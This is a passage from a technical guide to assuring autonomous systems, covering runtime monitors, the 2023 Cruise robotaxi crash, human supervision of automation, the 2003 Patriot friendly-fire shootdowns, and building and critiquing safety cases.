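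A monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs may flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. A giant inflatable gorilla outside a car showroom may be new to the network but need no response. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may look so much like an empty road that the monitor detects nothing unusual. Bloomfield and Rushby describe deliberately altered images that look unchanged to people but make a network give a completely different answer, and small stickers on a traffic sign can have the same effect. Such an image may be close enough to the training data for the monitor to accept it.

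### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a vehicle makes 100,000 decisions and faces a real hazard in one of them. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of safe situations. On average, that gives 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, the 100,000 decisions take less than three hours, and a false alarm occurs about every 100 seconds.

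Even if the monitor caught every hazard, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, because the 99,999 safe decisions would still produce just as many false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would make about half the alarms real. Engineers can also set the system to ignore an alarm until it has repeated several times. This works well if false alarms are independent, but a shadow that causes one will often still be there a tenth of a second later. A one-second hold like Uber's would also add 15 metres to the distance the car in the worked example needs to stop.

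Whether to act on alarms that are nearly always false depends on how bad a needless fallback is. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, falling back is worthwhile when the outcome it would prevent is more than 100 times as bad as a needless fallback. Easing off the accelerator does so little harm that a car could do it at every alarm, but an emergency stop with a lorry close behind could injure someone each time.

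*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that can gather more information before it intervenes. The example is a drone that must avoid no-fly zones on limited power. The monitor estimates where the drone will go next, using motion sensors and photographs matched to stored images of the ground. If the path looks safe, the drone continues. If the estimate is too uncertain, the monitor can use power to take another photograph or get a satellite position. If the estimate is still too uncertain and no power is left for more checks, the monitor orders a change of course. Duracz and colleagues warn that overly cautious criteria for intervening can cause needless corrections, or even make a stable system unstable.

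### The cost of needless fallbacks

Cruise's driverless taxis had problems with sudden braking and unwanted stops. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) records that Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because the software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Braking then makes a rear-end collision more likely. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise cars in San Francisco began almost as soon as the service did in 2022, along with accusations that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the city reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. Delaying an ambulance can cause a death that would not appear in any count of the taxis' collisions.

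These problems get worse if a whole fleet uses the same monitor. Suppose 500 taxis have a monitor that flags thick fog as unfamiliar and stops the car. Each stop may be reasonable for that taxi, but if fog covers the city at rush hour, 500 stationary cars could block streets that fire engines need. An assurer therefore has to test the fallback for the fleet as well as for a single car. Operators who get tired of interruptions may also switch the monitor off.

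### Checking the mission as well as the driving

A machine can avoid every collision and still carry out its task in a harmful way, like a supply lorry that takes a short cut through a closed area. In a June 2026 study, Tsai and Hariri tested whether a monitor could catch this kind of error. They corrupted the commands that a planner sent to a simulated car, so that the car would miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel allowance before reaching its goal.

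The study compared six configurations, each in 108 runs with faults. Its own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the driving unsafe or the mission impossible. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted zone | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
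| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance program (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The three monitors that checked only driving safety could not detect mission faults, because they had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. The monitor in the second row is a fairer comparison because it did check the mission, but it checked only the present state, and the car completed no more missions with it than with no monitor. Most of the improvement came from prediction. When Tsai and Hariri shortened their own monitor's look-ahead to one or two steps, the car completed 52 to 54 per cent of missions, compared with 72 or 73 per cent for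 four or more steps. In a smaller test of 36 runs, with a trained network in place of the rule-based planner, their monitor raised the completion rate from 28 to 75 per cent.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which their monitor was unsuccessful. The fallback activated in all of them but failed to rescue the mission. In 24, the driving itself became unsafe, and in nine, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. They conclude that the fallback needs more improvement than the detection does. Nobody had shown that slowing down and staying in lane would be enough in dense traffic, so the design lacked the proven controller that a Simplex guarantee depends on.

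When there was no fault, the monitor still rejected 8 per cent of good commands with a look-ahead of four steps, 11 per cent with six and 2 per cent with eight. This irregular pattern may be due to chance. The mission success rates and fallback counts in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six runs for each setting.

The simulator, highway-env, is a simple model of traffic without realistic sensors or changes in road grip, so perception errors, the main weakness of real monitors, played little part. The 108 runs shared three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. Because they are not fully independent, the reported margins of error, eight or nine percentage points, are probably too small. The study is good evidence that a monitor for collisions will miss other kinds of failure, but its 73 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how a real vehicle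 would perform.

### A monitor that pilots accept

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is a successful runtime monitor. It protects against a single hazard, a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because of distraction or loss of consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them.

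The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When this escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the escape path. The calculation is similar to the one for the braking car, except that the aircraft climbs instead of stopping.

Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was near would be useless to them. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting until the escape path has almost run out satisfies this rule in most cases, because a pilot who intends to pull up will usually have done so by then. The rule is probably much of the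 reason pilots came to accept a system that can take the controls from them. According to Defence Blog, they can also override it. Intervening so late leaves a thin safety margin, which depends on an accurate map and an accurate position.

In one case where the benefit is hard to dispute, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was the fourth confirmed save. A later AFRL account lists ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved. The laboratory's highest published count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but it is undated, so the current total may be higher. These counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and needless activations, so they don't measure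 how often it works.

The F-35 began using Auto GCAS in 2019, and a report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, concludes that small civil aircraft could use it. Its success would be harder to repeat in a car. Auto GCAS avoids the ground, which doesn't move and which surveyors can map in advance, so it needs no trained network to recognise it. The aircraft also nearly always has empty sky above it to escape into. Air Combat Command describes an extension that avoids other aircraft, which is harder because they move and may turn unexpectedly.

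### Choosing a safe way to stop

A driverless car has nowhere equivalent to escape to, so its fallback is usually some way of stopping, and engineers have to decide which way suits each problem. A technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, explains Cruise's scheme (Cruise, 2024). A car with a serious malfunction would pull over at the side of the road. A car that had lost part of its main driving software would slow gradually and avoid high-risk places such as intersections, and one that had lost all of it would stop quickly in its lane.

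The industry calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, this condition is defined only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option available. A car that pulls over reaches a minimal risk condition even if staying still would have been much safer.

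### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below come from Exponent's reconstruction.

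| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | – | The software labels her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
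| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | The taxi moves off to pull over, later reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | A wheel slips because her body resists the motion |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi comes to rest |

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the estimated severity of the impact, which depended partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred the location from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors that supplied those tracks could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software directed the taxi to stop in the outermost lane.

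The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, and the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The taxi started to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it had come to rest. Exponent calls the software's mistaken identification of a side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. It says that correcting either error would probably have kept the taxi still.

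Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The intended functionality itself failed, which is the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. The post-collision software relied on the same kind of object tracking that had just lost track of the woman, so the fallback was most likely to go wrong when the main system had already failed. The left side camera showed her lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

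A simple wheel check, unrelated to recognising people, finally stopped the taxi. It detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the taxi into a degraded state that required it to stop. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. He also found that remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over, so they could not assess the situation before it moved.

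### What the taxi should have done

Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from remote staff before moving, because its recent data suggested that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent similarly concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

A taxi that always stays put after a collision, even a minor scrape, may leave its passengers in a live traffic lane, where another vehicle could hit them. A more sensible rule would let the taxi move only if it can account for everyone who was near it just before the collision. This would sometimes block a lane for several minutes while staff checked the cameras, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone under a car.

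Exponent and Koopman differ more over the first impact. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, because even drivers who expect a hazard typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond. Koopman holds the taxi to a higher standard. It had accelerated while the woman crossed its lane, and although it tracked both her and the Nissan, it didn't account for a possible collision between them. Exponent's calculation supports part of his criticism. A brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, as she landed in the lane, would have prevented it, but the taxi's command came about half a second later. A human driver might well have hit her too, but companies promote driverless cars partly for their faster reactions.

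### The recall and the loss of trust

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the collision detection system could wrongly make a vehicle try to pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Every vehicle with that software could have made the same mistake, though it took an unusual accident to reveal it. Cruise corrected the software in its supervised test cars.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the taxi had moved again and dragged the woman. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Executives had planned to show officials a video of what had happened without describing it. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing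 the video properly. The firm said the evidence did not establish that anyone had deliberately misled the regulators, but it had not interviewed the regulators.

Cruise later admitted that its conduct had been more serious. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to NHTSA. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* mentions a further $112,500 fine from the state's utilities commission, and the radio station KSFO reported a $1.5 million fine from NHTSA.

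These penalties total about $2.1 million, which was probably a small part of what the accident cost Cruise. The company stopped operating for a time and cancelled its plans to expand. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its employees.

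## Relying on a human supervisor

A person supervising an autonomous system can use common sense in situations that nobody programmed it to handle, but they have to find out about a problem and correct it before the harm happens. Makers often point to a human supervisor when people question whether their systems are safe. Uber relied on the operator in its test car, and Cruise had remote staff who could connect to its taxis.

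How long it takes to correct a failure depends partly on the type of supervision. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes three types. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system carries on unless a person intervenes. With a fully autonomous system, nobody can intervene in time. The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system continues before someone corrects it. Suppose a faulty gun fires at a wrong target every four seconds. If its supervisor takes 20 seconds to recognise the fault and switch the gun off, it will fire about five times. If the gun has to wait for approval, it can fire at a wrong target only when the person makes a mistake too.

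### A time budget for the supervisor

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to respond. All of this has to happen after the hazard becomes visible and before it causes harm.

Suppose a partly automated car is travelling at 75 mph (33.5 metres per second) towards a stationary car that comes into view 200 metres ahead. The automation doesn't react. If the driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared, the time left before braking must begin is

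t = (D − v²/(2a))/v = (200 − 33.5²/(2 × 7))/33.5 = 3.6 seconds,

where D is the distance, v the speed and a the braking. The table uses plausible times for each step. The second driver looks down at a screen just as the stationary car comes into view, and looks up only when an alert sounds five seconds later.

| Step | Driver watching the road | Driver looking at a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
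| Understand | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Move foot to brake | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 1.5 s | 6.5 s |

The first driver starts braking with about two seconds to spare. The second hits the stationary car after 6.0 seconds, half a second before they would have reached the brake. This driver could safely have looked away for at most 2.1 seconds, compared with 7.0 seconds at 45 mph, so lowering the speed gives a distracted supervisor much more time.

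### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

If a machine needs human intervention once every 100 hours, a supervisor who works 1,500 hours a year gets 15 chances a year to practise taking over. If engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, the supervisor gets one chance every six or seven years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with US Army air-defence systems. He writes that people who no longer control a system directly are slower to detect a problem and to take over, and may also lose their basic skills.

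Attention fades as well, because watching for something that almost never happens is hard and stressful. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even an alert operator may defer to the machine and accept a wrong answer because its earlier answers were right. This is a separate problem from boredom, since an alarm can regain an operator's attention without giving them a reason to doubt the machine.

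Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured automation complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Small groups of volunteers flew a simple simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to step in if it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either about 56 or about 88 per cent, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the system's misses when its reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught misses efficiently in both conditions.

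These results suggest that the volunteers could detect the misses but gave their attention to other tasks once the automation seemed predictable. A desktop simulation differs greatly from a cockpit, and even the better automation missed one fault in eight, far too many for a fielded system. The experiment also compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show how quickly supervision declines as a machine improves.

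That decline can cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisors catch 90 per cent of them, so ten cause accidents. Engineers then reduce the errors to 20, but the supervisors relax and catch only 60 per cent. Eight errors now cause accidents, so accidents have fallen by only 20 per cent although errors have fallen by 80 per cent. If the supervisors caught only 40 per cent, there would be 12 accidents, more than before the improvement.

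### Drivers supervising partly automated cars

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two night-time crashes in early 2024 of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In San Antonio, one car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. A week later in Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and killed the drivers of both. The recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

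The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen. According to the Associated Press article *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*, he was looking for a charging station. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

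Ford's cars track the driver's eyes and give a first warning after five seconds of looking away, the same delay as in the worked example. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second is enough to reset it, a driver could look away for 4.5 seconds out of every five, or 90 per cent of the time, without a warning. The system also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in their view of the road.

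The drivers could not rely on the car to make up for their inattention. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid false alarms and sudden braking in fast traffic. Drivers had to compensate for this limitation, but the owner's manual, which warned of others, did not mention it. The separate emergency braking system could in principle react to a stationary vehicle, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to do so in conditions like these.

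The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers who repeatedly glance away for short periods, detect whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and keep emergency braking switched on during BlueCruise. It also criticised a setting that let the cars cruise at up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This doesn't contradict the criticism, because a system can work as designed and still let its supervisor stop watching.

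Two crashes can't show how often such systems cause accidents, and the Philadelphia driver might have crashed in any car. The Associated Press reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the hearing that drivers using partial automation are much more likely than others to focus on phones or screens. If she is right, the systems reduce attention, but their effect on crashes also depends on how many errors they prevent. The NTSB doubts that the national crash data are complete, partly because manufacturers don't always learn of a crash.

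### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. The Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army began using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, because they arrived too fast for people to control each step.

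On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have.

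The battery also sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself as friendly, and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had limited information about other aircraft in the area. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

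Patriot units then put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. Hawley describes how this precaution failed when radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. The officer wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three people. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

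The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same skies. If each of the 60 or so Patriot batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have led to two or three mistaken engagements. The board judged that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

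Hawley led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance afterwards, but *Patriot Wars* gives his own views, which go further than the published official findings.

| Question | Published official findings | Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| How did the Tornado engagement happen? | The crew launched the missile; the Ministry of Defence does not name the operating mode | Uncritical reliance on automatic mode made both shootdowns likely |
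| What led to the F/A-18 engagement? | Patriot classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile; the Defense Science Board says data are often too limited to establish exact causes | A false track, then an order that triggered an automatic launch |
| Why did crews trust the system? | They were following their training | The Army became complacent after 1991 and cut crews' training and experience |
| Were there warnings? | The electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises | He had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper |

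The lesson for designers depends on the operating mode, which is uncertain. If the Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado, as the British summary suggests, requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew would have approved the launch. The F/A-18 shootdown supports the case against automatic mode more directly, but the details come from Hawley. His 1992 warning is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although it was unpublished at the time. The Army's laboratory released a version only in 2005, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the original was.

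### What changed after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

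The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the identification system and sharing more information between air-defence units. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the equipment.

The Army added further checks on decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer and that crews still moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

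### Approval or veto

Approval and veto differ mainly when the supervisor does nothing, because a system that needs approval then waits, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. Designers should ask which result would do less harm. A delivery robot can safely wait at the kerb until someone approves a crossing. An air-defence battery that waits may let a missile through, and Hawley accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm people who have to approve every shot. A battery could require approval by default and switch to automatic mode only during such an attack. That would have suited a war with nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, but crews would need practice in switching.

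ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. A minimum would prevent the most hopelessly rushed supervision, but the crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Extra seconds help only if the supervisor uses them to get new evidence, for example by watching whether a suspected missile changes course.

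A supervisor who can override a machine can also do so wrongly, so designers can't treat human controls purely as a protection. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

### Alerts, training and workload

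An alert has to come early enough to leave time for the remaining steps. In the worked example, a warning after two seconds would give the distracted driver just enough time to stop. But it would also sound during some harmless glances, and frequent false warnings could teach drivers to ignore it. An alert is more useful if it tells the supervisor what is wrong. A driver who hears "stationary car ahead" can respond sooner than one who hears a general warning tone and has to work out the problem.

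Training should include cases where the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Army investigators criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, according to Hawley. A better exercise would show a crew a convincing missile track, give them a way to check it, and sometimes make "don't fire" the correct answer. Simulators can provide this practice, but Hawley warns that it's hard to train people for the extreme situations where they are most likely to need it.

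Supervisors also have less time for each machine as the number of machines grows. Suppose each taxi in a fleet requests help once every two hours on average, and a supervisor takes an average of two minutes to handle a request. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary, the average wait is about 50 seconds when one supervisor covers 20 taxis and about five and a half minutes when one covers 50. These figures assume that the taxis need help independently of one another. If fog causes all the taxis in a group of 20 to request help at once, the last one waits about 38 minutes.

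### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds to a vehicle's request for help or confirms a route while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes through a data link, so even a short delay leaves less time to react. Remote assistance is much easier to make safe if the vehicle can wait safely for a response. For example, a taxi that has stopped in a quiet street can wait while a person checks whether a road is closed.

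Cruise's taxi in San Francisco began to pull over before its remote staff could assess the situation. Even if the software had needed their permission to move, they would have had to see the side camera's picture to locate the woman, because the software had lost track of her.

An assurer should therefore test the vehicle, the connection and the supervisor together, including when the connection drops, the video freezes or several calls are waiting. The vehicle also needs a safe response if nobody answers, because it can't always stay where it is.

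### When supervision deserves credit in a safety argument

Organisations sometimes count supervision as a safeguard simply because somebody is present. Hawley writes that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting a requirement for "positive human control" of air defences. An assurer should first estimate the risk without a supervisor, then reduce the estimate only for hazards where there is evidence that a supervisor can help.

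For each of those hazards, the supervisor needs enough time, the authority to intervene, a working control, and information that doesn't depend entirely on the machine's judgement. The Patriot crew saw a symbol that represented the computer's conclusion, and had few other ways to identify the object. The computer's mistake made theirs more likely, so the crew was not an independent safeguard.

If these conditions are met, testers can measure how often supervisors succeed. They can insert simulated failures without warning, including late in a long shift, and count how many people respond correctly in time. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors miss no more than one failure in ten, testers need 29 successes in a row, or 46 trials with one miss. The trials should involve many different supervisors, because 29 successes by the best operator are little evidence of how the others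 would perform. Testers also need separate results for different kinds of failure, because a driver who always notices the car drifting in its lane may still miss a stationary car.

Frequent tests may keep supervisors more alert than they would be in ordinary service, which would make the results too favourable. One solution is to keep inserting simulated failures after the system enters service, at the same rate as in the trials, as long as the exercise can't endanger anyone. This gives supervisors practice and shows whether their performance is declining. The assurer should also repeat the measurement after a major software improvement, since supervisors who see fewer failures may pay less attention.

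## Writing and judging the safety case

Before fielding an autonomous system, a developer may have a hazard analysis, test results, simulations, a runtime monitor and a human supervisor. None of these shows by itself that the system is safe. A safety case connects them, so a reader can see which evidence supports each claim and which claims would lose support if one piece turned out to be wrong.

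A claim is a statement definite enough to be true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night". Evidence is a test result, analysis or observation that bears on a claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. It usually breaks a large claim into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. An assumption is something the argument needs but doesn't try to prove, often because its truth depends on other people.

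A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose the evidence for the claim about pedestrians is 500 successful test runs. A report that a car failed to detect a pedestrian at night is evidence against the claim itself (a rebutting defeater). The discovery that a technician deleted the failed runs casts doubt on the evidence (an undermining defeater). If every run took place under street lights, the evidence is sound but doesn't support a claim about unlit roads (an undercutting defeater). Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss because every figure in the document is correct.

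### A short case about road workers

A company runs driverless taxis in a city and wants to claim that they will not strike a road worker in a closed lane. Nobody can prove such an absolute claim, so the company instead claims that, by day and on streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, the fleet will strike a worker in a closed lane less than once in ten years. The taxis pass about 100,000 lane closures a year.

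The company argues that a taxi can hit such a worker only if it enters the closed lane and then fails to stop.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Subclaim 1 | The taxis recognise closed lanes and stay out of them |
| Evidence | The software stayed out of the lane in 1,990 of 2,000 recorded closures |
| Subclaim 2 | A taxi that enters a closed lane stops before it reaches a worker |
| Evidence | The taxi stopped in all 300 track tests with a dummy in a high-visibility jacket |
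| Assumption 1 | Road crews mark closures with cones in the standard way |
| Assumption 2 | A worker is in the taxi's path in one wrong entry out of 100 |

On these figures, taxis wrongly enter 0.5 per cent of closures, or 500 a year, and meet a worker in five of those 500. The 300 successes show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failing to stop is below about 1 per cent. The company multiplies the five encounters a year by 1 per cent and gets 0.05 strikes a year, or one in 20 years, which meets its claim.

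### How a reviewer would attack it

An independent reviewer should begin with the multiplication, which is valid only if a taxi that has missed the cones is no more likely than usual to miss the worker. But both subclaims depend on the same cameras and trained network, and low sun that hides the cones will often hide the person behind them. If taxis that miss the cones also miss half the workers, they will strike 2.5 workers a year, 50 times the company's figure, even if every test result is correct.

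The reviewer should then ask where the 2,000 recorded closures came from. If they came from the fleet's own logs, a person or a system had to notice each one before it was recorded. The collection may then be missing the closures that are hardest to recognise, so the true error rate could be well above 0.5 per cent.

The dummy stood upright in a bright jacket, but real workers kneel, lean into trenches and disappear behind machinery. Another 300 runs with the same dummy would not test those situations. The assumption about cones is also weak, because wind knocks cones over and crews move them to let a lorry in. The claim excludes workers who step out of the closed lane to direct traffic, so the vehicle could kill one of them even if the company had proved the claim.

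The company can answer several of these objections. It can take its test closures from the city's roadworks permits instead of its own logs, and repeat the track tests with missing cones and kneeling dummies. It can route taxis away from known roadworks, which reduces the number of passages below 100,000. To address the objection about shared cameras, it has to change the vehicle, for example by adding a radar-based emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle ahead. If the company won't make that change, it has to narrow the claim, perhaps by keeping taxis away from roadworks when the sun is low.

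### What the main guidance requires

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. The current edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added driverless lorries. The standard gives authors long lists of topics to consider but lets them choose the format of the case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's own text, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and calls for design teams to add topics of their own. With a good list, the taxi company might think about workers outside the cones.

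ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is an international technical specification that covers the whole life of an automated road vehicle, from design and testing to monitoring in service. It includes a layered structure for the safety case, an annex on AI, and a clause on defining how much risk is acceptable. The taxi company would have to justify "less than once in ten years" before collecting evidence that it met that figure. The specification does not apply to systems that were already in operation or development when it came out, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication.

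*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two as complementary. It argues that the older standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for shortfalls in intended functionality, are insufficient for self-driving cars.

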